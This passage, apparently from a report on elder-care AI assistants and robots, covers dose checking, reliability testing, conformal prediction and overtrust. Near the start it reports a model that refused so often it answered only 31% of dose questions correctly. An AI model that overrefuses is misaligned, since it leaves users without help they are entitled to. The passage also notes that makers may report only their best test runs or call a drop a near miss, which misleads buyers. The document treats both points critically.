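The safest way to handle doses is to use the language model only to interpret the woman's request for more paracetamol, and to have a simple program apply the limits. Suppose the label on her packet allows 1,000 mg every six hours and no more than 3,000 mg in 24 hours, as the US label for one common brand does. She took 1,000 mg at 8:00, 14:00 and 20:00, and asks for more at 2:00. Six hours have passed, but another dose would bring her 24-hour total to 4,000 mg, so the program refuses until 8:00.

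Such a program needs reliable records. Kousar and colleagues tried a rule checker that had to extract doses and times from people's own wording. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. A dispenser that records each dose removes most of that difficulty, but the woman may also have taken a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, so the assistant should check her full medicine list and ask about anything else she has taken. ATLAS usefully treats a fact that nobody has mentioned as unknown instead of assuming that it is absent.

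Asking for confirmation catches many recognition errors. If the assistant replies, "You have taken your tablets, is that right?", the user can correct it. Someone with dementia may agree with whatever the assistant suggests, so it should also check the dispenser. Cohn and colleagues propose letting carers correct the transcripts and adapting the recogniser to each speaker's voice. How the assistant responds to silence should depend on what it asked. If it asks whether the user needs help and hears nothing, it should call someone, but if it asks whether they have already taken a dose and hears nothing, it should not tell them to take one.

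An assistant should also refuse when it lacks the facts, but one that refuses too often is useless. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved no forbidden doses, but it answered only 31% of the questions correctly, fewer than it would have by always saying yes. People who never get an answer may start to guess. A refusal is much more useful if the assistant offers to phone the pharmacist.

For general advice, developers can add an inexpensive separate check that looks for age-related risks in a request and passes its reasoning to the main model. A check built by Fan and colleagues raised the share of safe answers from 39.6% to 91.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 89.8% to 94.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with the check, about one in 20 of Claude's answers was not safe.

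### The recordings that are missing

Speech researchers have few recordings of the people who most need these assistants. The studies of speech recognition and of calls for help left out many people with severe dementia or poor hearing, and recognisers perform worst on the oldest speakers. Recordings of people reading commands also don't show how someone sounds when tired, short of breath or without their dentures.

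Recordings of real emergencies are even scarcer. A person who has fallen may be calling from the floor of another room, and a stroke can slur speech. The Korean speakers recorded no real emergency in about 59 person-years of use. Even if each person called for help once every 20 years, collecting 100 calls would take about 2,000 person-years. Frailer people would call more often, but they are harder to recruit.

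Acted emergencies are easier to record than real ones, but they are likely to have the same weakness as acted falls. Telecare calls may be a better source, because operators speak every day to people who have just fallen. With those people's consent, recordings of the calls could show developers how older people ask for help in a real emergency.

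## How much testing proves that a system is reliable

Developers could train an assistant on recorded telecare calls to teach it how people ask for help, but they would need to test it on calls it has never processed to find out how often it misses a request. They have to keep this test evidence separate from the training data because a system can do well on examples it learned from and still fail on new ones. If they study the failures in a test, adjust the system and run the same test again, the test examples have become training data too.

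Showing that a system rarely fails can take far more trials than teaching it the task. GEN-1 learned some tasks from about an hour of robot data. If each attempt takes a minute, an hour of testing allows 60 attempts. A robot that fails on average once in 100 attempts would complete all 60 without a mistake more than half the time.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot drops someone in a fraction *p* of its lifts, and each lift is independent of the others. The chance that it completes *n* lifts without a drop is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate as high as *p*, a tester needs *n* to be so large that a robot with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a faultless run:

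(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is almost −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After *n* faultless trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, meaning that a machine with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than one time in 20.

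To show that it meets the illustrative target of one dropped person per 100,000 lifts, the robot has to complete about 300,000 lifts without a drop. At six lifts a day, that takes about 137 person-years. If the robot drops one person during the test, the calculation has to use the probability of at most one drop, and the number rises to about 4.74 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the target drop rate, or 474,000 lifts. With two drops, it rises to about 630,000.

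| Failure rate to rule out | Faultless trials needed | Time at six trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.4 person-years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 137 person-years |
| 1 in 1.1 million (upper limit from British risk guidance) | 3.3 million | 1,500 person-years |
| 1 in 110 million (broadly acceptable level) | 330 million | 150,000 person-years |

A robot that meets the target can still fail the test. If it drops one person per 100,000 lifts on average, it has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would have to drop no more than one person per 2.8 million lifts, which is almost 30 times better than the target.

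The same arithmetic applies to missed falls. A detector has to catch 29 real falls in a row to show a sensitivity above 90%, and 299 in a row to show one above 99%. Among people who fall on average 0.3 times a year, recording that many falls takes about 100 person-years of monitoring for the first target and 1,000 for the second.

The same rule would put GEN-1's failure rate below one in 600 if its run of 1,800 packed blocks had been a planned test. But Generalist was reporting its longest runs, and picking out the best run after the fact makes a machine look more reliable than it is.

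### Very low failure rates

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that testing alone could not show that the most critical computers, such as those that fly airliners, meet the failure rates expected of them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

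Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its developers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. By fitting a curve to the data, they predicted that the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

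Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain are rare. In one command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing made the software run only 3.7 times as long between failures. Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a faultless test should lead someone to expect if they have no other reason to trust the system:

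chance of running for a further time *t* without failure = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

Here *t*₀ is the length of the faultless test. A fall sensor that has worked for 30 days would have an even chance of working for another 30 and about an 8% chance of lasting another year. This estimate is too pessimistic for a sensor built from familiar parts, because engineers know how long such parts last. It is more accurate for new software.

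Most care machines have less extreme targets. One drop per 100,000 lifts is about 120 drops per million hours of lifting, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability, a range where testing is still possible. The brake in the robot's arm is harder to test. If it has to meet level e, with less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours, it needs 30 million hours of testing without a failure. That would take 3,400 years with one brake, or a little over three years with 1,000 brakes.

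Software that makes few decisions is an exception, provided that testers can run it much faster than real life. A dispenser that makes five dose decisions a day would take 164 years to make 300,000. A computer that takes a tenth of a second per decision could make them all in a little over eight hours. Butler and Finelli add that the tester has to know the right answer each time, which can take longer than running the program. The test would also cover only the calculation, not whether the drawer jams or the person swallows the tablets.

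### What driverless fleets have shown

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to compare injury rates. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

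Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has since driven 271 million miles with no one at the wheel, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Waymo counted 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,030. By Kalra and Paddock's method, 185 crashes are enough to measure the rate to within about 14%, so chance cannot explain the gap. Deaths are harder to judge because, at the human rate Kalra and Paddock used, only about three would be expected in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's fleet has had none, it is still just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that its death rate is no worse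 than that of human drivers.

In a separate comparison over about 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The size of the benefit depends on the method of comparison, and Hughes (2026) notes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data is much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Still, two separate comparisons found large reductions, which is strong evidence of a benefit.

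Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, so its first passengers rode before the evidence existed. Care robots may also have to be proven reliable through real use, but they have no such fleets. In June 2026, China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) called Hubei Giga World Robot's plan to place 100 humanoids in ordinary households a milestone. If each robot lifted a person six times a day, together they would reach 300,000 lifts in 500 days, but they are meant for cooking, laundry and tidying.

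Care also lacks the records that made the comparison with drivers possible. Police forces and insurers record crashes, and governments estimate how far people drive, but nobody routinely counts how many times carers lift someone at home. Even a robot maker with a perfect log of its own lifts would therefore have little to compare it with. Cars also all perform the same task, whereas care robots perform different ones, so evidence from a robot that carries drinks is of little use in judging one that helps people out of bed.

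### When a faultless test misleads

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but lifts of the same person are not, because they share a body, a bed and a strap. Suppose that one person in 100 has a posture that makes the strap slip once in 1,000 lifts, and that nobody else is ever dropped. The robot then drops one person per 100,000 lifts on average, so if lifts were independent, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a drop. But if the maker performs all 300,000 lifts on 20 people, there is an 82% chance that none of them has the posture and the robot drops nobody. With 3,000 people and 100 lifts each, that chance falls to about 6%. For the same number of lifts, testing many people is therefore much more likely to reveal such a fault than testing a few.

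The trials also have to match the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and that there is no method for using results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Austin was an exception to Waymo's lower crash rate, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). For a lifting robot, 300,000 lifts of healthy volunteers would be weak evidence of how reliably it lifts people with stiff joints and fragile skin. Lifts in a care home would be better evidence, but staff there may straighten a strap without thinking, and someone living alone has nobody to do that.

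Makers also have to report every test. A robot that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of a faultless run, so a company that started again after each drop would have about an even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts. If it published only that run, buyers could not tell it from a genuine result. ISO's technical report on testing personal care robots includes methods for checking the reliability of autonomous decisions, according to BSI, the British standards body. But since makers choose their own tests, two robots could pass after very different numbers of trials.

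### What an update does to past evidence

The rule of three also assumes that the machine stays the same. Strictly speaking, an update creates a new machine with no test record. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse that fault could be. They think the only way to be confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure that the repair caused.

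Suppose the robot drops someone at lift 100,000. If the maker leaves it unchanged, the robot needs another 374,000 lifts without a drop to reach the 474,000 required with one drop. If the maker repairs the cause and restarts the test, the robot needs only 300,000. Repairing the robot is right in any case, but the maker can't count the first 99,999 lifts as evidence for the repaired version.

Frequent updates can stop a maker from ever collecting enough evidence. If a maker updates its robots every 30 days and each robot does six lifts a day, it would need about 1,700 robots to complete 300,000 lifts on one version. Hubei Giga World's vice-president for research told China Daily that the company's robot keeps learning through daily use. This may well make it better at housework, but a robot that changes every day never builds up a test record for any one version.

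How much of the earlier test evidence still applies after an update depends on what changed. In conventional software, an engineer can often show that a new screen layout does not affect the code that controls the brake. But retraining a learned controller adjusts numbers that the software uses for every movement, so teaching the robot to handle a new kind of strap could change how it handles the old one. The maker can look for such changes by running the old and new versions on recordings of past lifts. The old evidence remains useful where both versions choose almost the same movement, but the new version needs fresh trials where they differ. If a voice assistant relies on another company's language model, that company may also replace the model without the assistant's maker testing the result.

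The simplest protection is to keep the brake, the strap and the limits on force separate from the software that talks to the user or plans a route. The maker can then update that software while the other parts stay the same for years and build up a long record.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need evidence besides test driving. GlobalSpec's account of their study lists accelerated testing, simulation, mathematical modelling, staged scenarios and pilot studies. The same methods could reduce the number of test lifts, but each replaces some trials with an assumption.

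In fault injection, testers cause a fault deliberately instead of waiting for it. Suppose the power fails during one lift in 10,000. A brake that failed to hold in one power cut out of ten would then cause one drop per 100,000 lifts, which is all the target allows. To leave room for other causes, the maker might aim for one failure in 100 power cuts. About 300 power cuts with a weighted dummy, in which the brake held every time, would show that, and a tester could run these in a few days. FailBench, the simulator mentioned earlier, also injects faults. However, testers can inject only the faults they have thought of, and the calculation depends on knowing how often the power fails.

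Simulation makes it easy to vary a patient's weight, the height of the bed and the grip of the floor over millions of lifts, but it cannot show the effects of anything its designers left out, such as a person grabbing the robot's arm in panic. A simulator deserves some trust if it predicts the results of real tests that its designers had not seen. Without that check, all the simulated lifts may rest on the same wrong assumption. Mathematical proofs have a similar limit. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a description of the machine and its surroundings rather than to the machine itself.

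Some systems can run in the background while a carer works as usual. The software decides whether it would release a dose or call for help, but only logs the decision, without showing it to the carer. With four medicine rounds a day, 1,000 residents would produce 300,000 dose decisions in 75 days, at almost no risk. Someone then has to review the cases where the software and the carer disagreed, because the carer is sometimes wrong, as the incomplete fall records in the Japanese care home showed. The method also works poorly for physical help. If a robot would have pulled a sleeve differently, nobody can tell from the log how the person's arm would have reacted.

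Staged release limits the harm while the evidence builds up. A maker could start with ten lifting robots, which would complete 3,000 lifts in 50 days. If there are no drops, it could move to 100 robots and 30,000 lifts, and then to 1,000 robots and 300,000 lifts, each over another 50 days. If the true rate were one drop per 1,000 lifts, the first stage would probably cause about three drops, whereas starting with all 1,000 robots could cause about 300 in the same time. The first ten users should know that they face the greatest risk, and should have a carer beside them. Since the carer may prevent some drops that the robot would have caused, the maker has to count every intervention as a possible drop.

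### Why two safeguards rarely multiply

A separate monitor, like the ones described earlier, seems to reduce the testing needed by more. Suppose a robot's controller starts a dangerous movement once in 1,000 lifts and its monitor misses one such movement in 100. If their failures are independent, the two rates multiply, and one dangerous movement per 100,000 lifts reaches the person. The maker could support that rate with 3,000 lifts in which the controller starts no dangerous movement and 300 staged dangerous movements that the monitor catches, instead of 300,000 lifts.

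Multiplying the two failure rates gives too low a figure if the controller and the monitor share a weakness. If a dark room causes a tenth of the controller's errors and also blinds the monitor, the robot would make a dangerous movement about once in 9,000 lifts, about 11 times the target rate. Testing might not reveal this. Butler and Finelli describe a pair of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they failed together as often as once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not detect it.

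There is good evidence that separately written programs share weaknesses. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of the same program each processed a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so a failure in one version is a sign that another may fail too. In elder care, for example, a person under a heavy blanket is hard for almost any camera-based system to see.

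A second system still helps. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, the evidence is clear that separately built versions bring some increase in reliability, though researchers disagree about how much. A maker can reduce the overlap between safeguards by choosing ones that work in different ways. A spring-loaded brake and a camera, for example, overlap far less than two cameras running two neural networks.

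### A structured safety argument

Since no single method is enough, safety engineers combine several in an argument often called a safety case. It starts with a claim, such as "this robot is safe enough to help Mrs Jones out of her chair", and divides it into smaller claims about the strap, the brake, the software and the training of carers. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, so that a reader can see whether it rests on 300 tests with a dummy or on somebody's opinion.

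CHIRON shows what the early stages of this work involve. It is a prototype robot that hangs from the ceiling and helps frail older adults with physical tasks and with reminders or guidance, according to the University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare*. This design avoids some hazards, since a robot on a ceiling track cannot tip over or block a doorway with its base. A team led by Praminda Caleb-Solly ran workshops with care providers and interviewed occupational therapists about how people with different impairments move. The team turned these accounts into detailed scenarios, examined the surroundings for hazards, and used the results to write a list of safety requirements.

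The team also trained early models to recognise the stages of standing up from a chair, because a robot that pulls before its user has leaned forward could unbalance them. The models could detect the patterns of two different people, which is enough to show that the idea works but far too few to estimate how often it fails. The team then surveyed care professionals about the training they would need, which matters because a safety argument may depend on a carer fitting a harness correctly.

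A safety argument can still be wrong, since the people who write it may overlook a hazard or give weak evidence too much weight. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even combining good evidence raises justified confidence only modestly. A company's record also helps less than one might expect. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and there is no other reason to trust it, the chance that the next product succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%. But for a lifting robot with a target of one drop per 100,000 lifts, a safety argument with a few hundred well-chosen tests per claim is a realistic way to reach a cautious first trial.

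### China's field trial

China is running a large government trial of elder-care robots from 2025 to 2027. *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知* (2025), a notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Civil Affairs, sets the terms. Companies apply voluntarily, so this is not a test that every robot must pass before sale. Participants must test a home robot in at least 200 households, using at least 200 units, for at least six months. For robots in communities or care institutions, the minimum is 20 sites and 20 units. The tasks range from conversation to moving, bathing and feeding people who cannot care for themselves.

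A trial in 200 homes for six months amounts to 100 person-years. Robots making six lifts a day in each home would complete 219,000 lifts, and if they dropped nobody, the trial would show a drop rate below one in 73,000, close to the illustrative target. A fall detector in the same homes would meet about 30 falls and would have to detect all of them to show a sensitivity above 90%. The minimum for institutions provides much weaker evidence. Twenty robots that each made six lifts a day for six months would complete about 22,000 lifts. Even with no drops, this could only rule out rates above one in 7,300, but a robot in a busy care home might lift far more often.

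The terms sensibly require companies to have staff responsible for safe operation, to report the causes of safety incidents and how they fixed them, and to write a report every two months. The ministries can end a company's participation if it has an accident or leaves a serious hazard uncorrected. This protects the people in the trial, but it may also tempt a company to describe a drop as a near miss.

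But two of the terms make it hard to learn a failure rate. Companies are expected to improve their products during the trial, so the 219,000 lifts could be spread over many versions of a robot. The notice also defines the fault rate as the share of units that develop a fault at any point. A robot that stops once in six months therefore counts the same as one that stops every day, and a robot that drops someone without breaking down might not count at all. The companies have to complete their projects within two years of being chosen, and the ministries announced their list in September 2025, according to China Daily's *Strong policy support* (2026). The companies may still have time to freeze the software for the last six months and record every harmful failure along with the number of lifts, doses and alarms.

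## Human fallback and misplaced trust

A robot that has not yet proved reliable can still avoid some harm by asking a person before it acts. Suppose it would choose the wrong object for five requests out of 100. It asks about ten of the requests, including four of those five. If the person always answers correctly, only one mistake in 100 remains, even though the robot itself chooses no better than before. This works only if the robot can tell which choices are doubtful and can reach a good human fallback, meaning a person who takes over decisions that a machine cannot make safely.

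### Conformal prediction

A language model can attach a confidence to each possible answer, but in the painkiller test models were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns these unreliable figures into a rule for when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In one example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

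1. The language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. The developers collect *N* past cases and mark the right option in each. The score for a case is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model nearly missed it.
3. The developers choose the share of cases they want to cover, 1 − ε. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*N* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. This score is *q*.
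4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one option is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose there are 99 past cases and the target is 90%. The developers take the 90th score, which is 0.8 in this example, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2. The 84-year-old woman asks for her tablets. The model gives 0.55 to the evening box, 0.35 to the painkillers and very little to anything else. Two options remain, so the robot asks which she means. When she asks for her walking frame, only one option remains, with a confidence of 0.93, so the robot fetches it.

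The method guarantees that, at least 90% of the time, the right option is among those the robot keeps. If the new case is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among the 99 old scores, and 90 of those places are no higher than the 90th score. This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters, the planned steps were still right 87% of the time, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

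In the hardest test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. It asked for help in 92% of the trials and completed 74% of the tasks correctly, against a target of 75%. When it never asked, it completed 38% correctly. A robot that asks on nearly every task saves a carer little time, though newer models would probably ask less.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average, so a robot can meet it while failing a minority of users badly. Suppose that one request in ten comes from people with slurred speech. A robot that keeps the right option 95% of the time for everyone else and 45% of the time for them still reaches 90% overall. Developers can calibrate separately for such a group only if they have past cases from it.

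High targets also need many cases. With fewer than 999, no score is high enough to support a target of 99.9%, so the robot has to ask every time. Collecting 999 is feasible, since Ren and colleagues labelled 400 multi-step examples in about four hours. The illustrative target of one failure in 100,000 for a lifting robot would need 99,999 cases.

The new cases also have to resemble the old ones. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot arm in a toy kitchen should request help. The researchers set the method to miss no more than 20% of the moments when help was needed. In familiar conditions it caught about 80% of them, but only a third of its requests were necessary. When the researchers moved the objects and added new ones, the guarantee no longer applied. The method then made many needless requests, and its accuracy was close to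 chance. Software the researchers trained on step-by-step labels also got worse, but by less.

An update can break the guarantee too, even if the home stays the same. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that changing how a robot chooses its movements may change the situations it gets into, so that the old scores no longer describe them. A maker that updates its robots every month would therefore need to recalibrate them each time.

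Ren and colleagues also assumed that the robot could carry out whichever step it chose. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) removed that assumption. Its robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and compares the outcomes with the instruction. It acts if one fits, asks a question if several fit, and asks a person to take over the controls if none does. The researchers calibrated it on 80 cases with a target of 85%. In a task of putting a cup into one of two bins, people had to intervene in 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and corrected it at will. These figures count each question as a single step, which is reasonable in a laboratory, but a question can be a far greater burden if it wakes someone at three in the morning.

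### Who answers

Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the person answers faithfully. The older person is the nearest source of help and can answer within seconds. She also knows best what she wants, unless she has dementia. *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a nursing assistant in Chengdu: "He wants to stand up, but says 'sit down' instead." If the person in the opening example answers three of the ten questions wrongly, the total is four mistakes in 100, hardly better than the five the robot would have made without asking.

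A relative usually knows the person's habits and may notice that "sit down" is the wrong way round. But a daughter at work may be driving or in a meeting, and even a few trivial questions a day could lead her to mute her phone. She can help with questions about preferences and routines that can wait until lunchtime, but she is a poor fallback when her father is halfway out of bed.

Staff at an alarm centre answer calls at night and can cover many homes, but they know only what is on their screens, and sending someone takes time. Cameras would show them more, but a professional carer interviewed for *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (Wangmo, Tian and colleagues, 2025) worried that staff would then judge from a distance whether a call was urgent, and come later or not at all.

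A remote operator can see through the robot's cameras and move it, so they are the best person to free a robot stuck in a doorway. However, the operator may never have met the user, cannot feel a stiff shoulder through the controls, and can steer only one robot at a time. A broadband fault cuts off this help completely, possibly just when the robot needs it.

Care homes have staff on site, but those staff are already busy. The assistants in Chengdu described checking rooms every two hours at night and answering residents who pressed the call bell repeatedly. One asked whether she would also have to watch for the robot malfunctioning while caring for people.

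A sensibly designed system sends each question to whoever can answer it best. It asks the user what they want to drink, asks a pharmacist about an uncertain dose, and refers a possible fall to the alarm centre. It also has a time limit for each question and a default action if nobody answers.

### A staffing example

Suppose that a centre supports robots in 1,000 homes. Each robot makes 40 decisions a day and sends an operator questions about 5% of them, or two a day. Each question takes six minutes to answer, so the centre's 2,000 daily questions take 200 hours. If an operator spends six and a half hours of each shift answering questions, the centre needs about 31 shifts a day, or one for every 32 homes.

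The result depends mostly on how often the robots request human help. The food-sorting robot did so at 58% of its steps. At that rate, the centre would need about 357 shifts a day, one for every three homes, and the robots would save very little labour.

Averages also hide the waiting. Suppose that 100 of the questions arrive at random between midnight and six in the morning. Two operators could finish the work in five of the six hours, but questions would often arrive together. A standard queueing formula gives these waits:

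| Operators on duty | Questions that have to wait | Average wait, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 14 minutes |
| 3 | 30% | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 4 | 10% | 16 seconds |

With only two operators, a person could be left hanging in a lifting robot for 15 minutes while the operators handled less urgent requests, such as one about a cup of tea. Answering urgent requests first would help a great deal. But the formula assumes that requests from different homes are independent. If a power cut caused 300 robots to request help at once, three operators would need ten hours to answer them all. Centres therefore need robots that can wait safely, as well as enough staff for an ordinary night.

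### Trust and trustworthiness

A machine can request human help only when it detects that it may be wrong. A person has to notice its other mistakes, and whether they do depends on how far they trust the machine. Trust here means acting on a machine's advice, or letting it act, without checking. A machine is trustworthy if it is reliable enough for the task. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) defines trust as being firmly convinced that a person or thing is reliable, but that conviction can be wrong.

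In a well-known experiment on misplaced trust at Georgia Tech, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led 42 volunteers, most of them students, to a room, according to ZME Science (2016). For some of them, it went to the wrong room or broke down on the way. The researchers then released smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the volunteers still followed the robot. *The Development of Overtrust* reports that some did so even after noticing that it was going the wrong way, and that people in the team's earlier virtual tests had not followed a faulty robot. Fear may make people more willing to hand over a decision, but the volunteers may also have assumed that the researchers had planned a safe way out.

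More recent experiments with other groups also found that people relied too much on automated advice. In an experiment reported by UC Merced (2024), about two-thirds of people changed their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions when a robot disagreed with them, even though the researchers had told them its abilities were limited. The robot's advice was random. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a computer aid gave correct advice 87% of the time, and people agreed with it in 71% of the trials where it was wrong.

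*I am Robot, Your Health Adviser for Older Adults* (Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues, 2023) tested older adults in a situation closer to care. A fictional dispenser supplied vitamins and supplements, and the researchers told participants to ask a small humanoid robot about them. For some participants, the robot recommended a supplement that the dispenser had not supplied. These participants still trusted it, and those who trusted it more were more willing to follow its advice. An extra vitamin is usually harmless, but some supplements interact with blood thinners, and the participants had no easy way to tell whether the robot was right.

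People react differently when they can see the mistake. In their earlier pilot, *Friendly but faulty*, Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues (2022) had a robot make an error in a medication task. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, older adults' trust fell significantly, and a warm manner did not restore it. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) also dispute the common assumption that expressive robots keep people's trust after a mistake. They think people stop seeing an expressive robot's mistake as just a technical fault.

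People can also regain trust in a robot that is still making mistakes. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), robots made deliberate errors while bathing and feeding people. Among ten younger adults, trust in the bathing robot fell at first, then returned to its starting level although the errors continued. Trust in the feeding robot stayed low, perhaps because a misplaced spoon is harder to ignore than a missed patch of skin.

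Together these experiments suggest that people judge a robot by the errors they notice. This offers little protection in elder care, where a wrong tablet can look much like the right one.

### Too little trust, and what carers fear

Distrust can also cause harm. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* warns that it can keep older people from using a robot even when the benefits are clear. The people who lay on the floor without pressing their alarms show how serious it can be to leave a device unused, though distrust was only one of their reasons.

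Families may refuse before the older person has a say. For *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, AboJabel and Abo-Rass (2025) interviewed 20 adult children who cared for a parent, and 18 strongly opposed using a robot, even for a few hours. Their main reason was a duty to look after their parents themselves. They also feared malfunctions, and one daughter imagined a robot mixing up the medicines and killing the woman it looked after. Most had never heard of care robots before the interview, but the fear of a medicine mix-up is reasonable.

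Some of the 31 nursing assistants in Chengdu wanted robots to sort medicines, because they worried about making mistakes themselves. Others doubted that a robot could tell pain from a wish for attention, or would notice that someone's leg did not bend while the robot was putting trousers on them. Most had never used a care robot, so their answers are better evidence about care work than about how robots perform.

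In Switzerland, Wangmo and colleagues interviewed 67 older people, relatives and professional carers. Some of the professionals feared that colleagues would believe a device over the person wearing it. One said it might be harder to take people's needs seriously when "clear facts" contradicted them. In such cases, the human fallback trusts the device too much. If a wristband reports a normal night and a man says he was awake in pain, the carer should treat his account as evidence that the wristband missed something.

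People who already need care may be more open to robots than others expect. In *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues (2023) asked 1,273 American adults to imagine living in a nursing home where either a person or a robot looked after them. On a scale from 0 to 6, average comfort was 4.39 with a human carer and 3.71 with a robot. Among the 114 people who said they needed nursing care, comfort did not differ significantly between the two. Across the whole sample, the gap was smaller for help with washing (0.56) than for being given a glass of water (0.78), the opposite of what the researchers had expected, possibly because being washed by a machine is less embarrassing than being washed by a stranger.

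The finding is a useful warning against deciding for people who need care, but it is tentative. It rests on a single yes-or-no question in an online survey, and 74% of those who answered yes were men, although most of the full sample were women. People with severe dementia are unlikely to have taken part. Comfort with an imagined robot also does not show whether a real one deserves to be trusted.

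### How a good machine weakens its fallback

A carer who checks a machine's work has less reason to look closely as the machine improves. Suppose a dispenser makes one error in 1,000 doses, and a carer who oversees 40 doses a day notices 90% of the errors. One error in 10,000 doses then reaches a resident. The maker then reduces the error rate to one in 5,000 doses, so an error occurs about every four months instead of every 25 days. If the carer checks less carefully as a result and notices only 40% of the errors, about 1.2 errors in 10,000 doses reach a resident, slightly more than before the improvement. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how testing the machine alone can miss a change in how carefully the carer checks it.

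Carers' skills can also fade. If a robot does nearly all the lifting and fails once in 1,000 lifts, a carer responsible for 20 lifts a day has to take over about every 50 days, probably in a hurry and with a frightened person in the sling. Lifting is hard even for people who do it daily. One assistant in Chengdu recalled falling together with a heavy resident during a move.

Some obvious remedies have done poorly in tests. Explaining the computer aid's advice raised people's stated trust from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7, but they followed its wrong advice just as often. In the UC Merced study, most people changed their minds even after being warned that the robot's advice could be wrong. Yuan and colleagues' method has the advantage that nobody has to watch the robot all the time. But their experiments measured how often people stepped in, not how well people respond to a rare question after weeks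 without one.

Making checking an active task may work better. A care home could occasionally put a harmless wrong tablet in a tray and record whether staff notice, much as airport security inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. Staff could also write down which tablets they expect before they see the machine's choice. For lifting, carers could do one transfer in ten with an ordinary hoist to stay in practice in case the robot stops working. This would give up a tenth of the labour saved, and a home that had already cut its staff to match the robot might not have enough people to do it.

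## Whether machines can replace human carers

When a care home cuts staff because a robot does some of their work, the robot has replaced people as well as tasks. Arguments about care robots often confuse these two kinds of replacement, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

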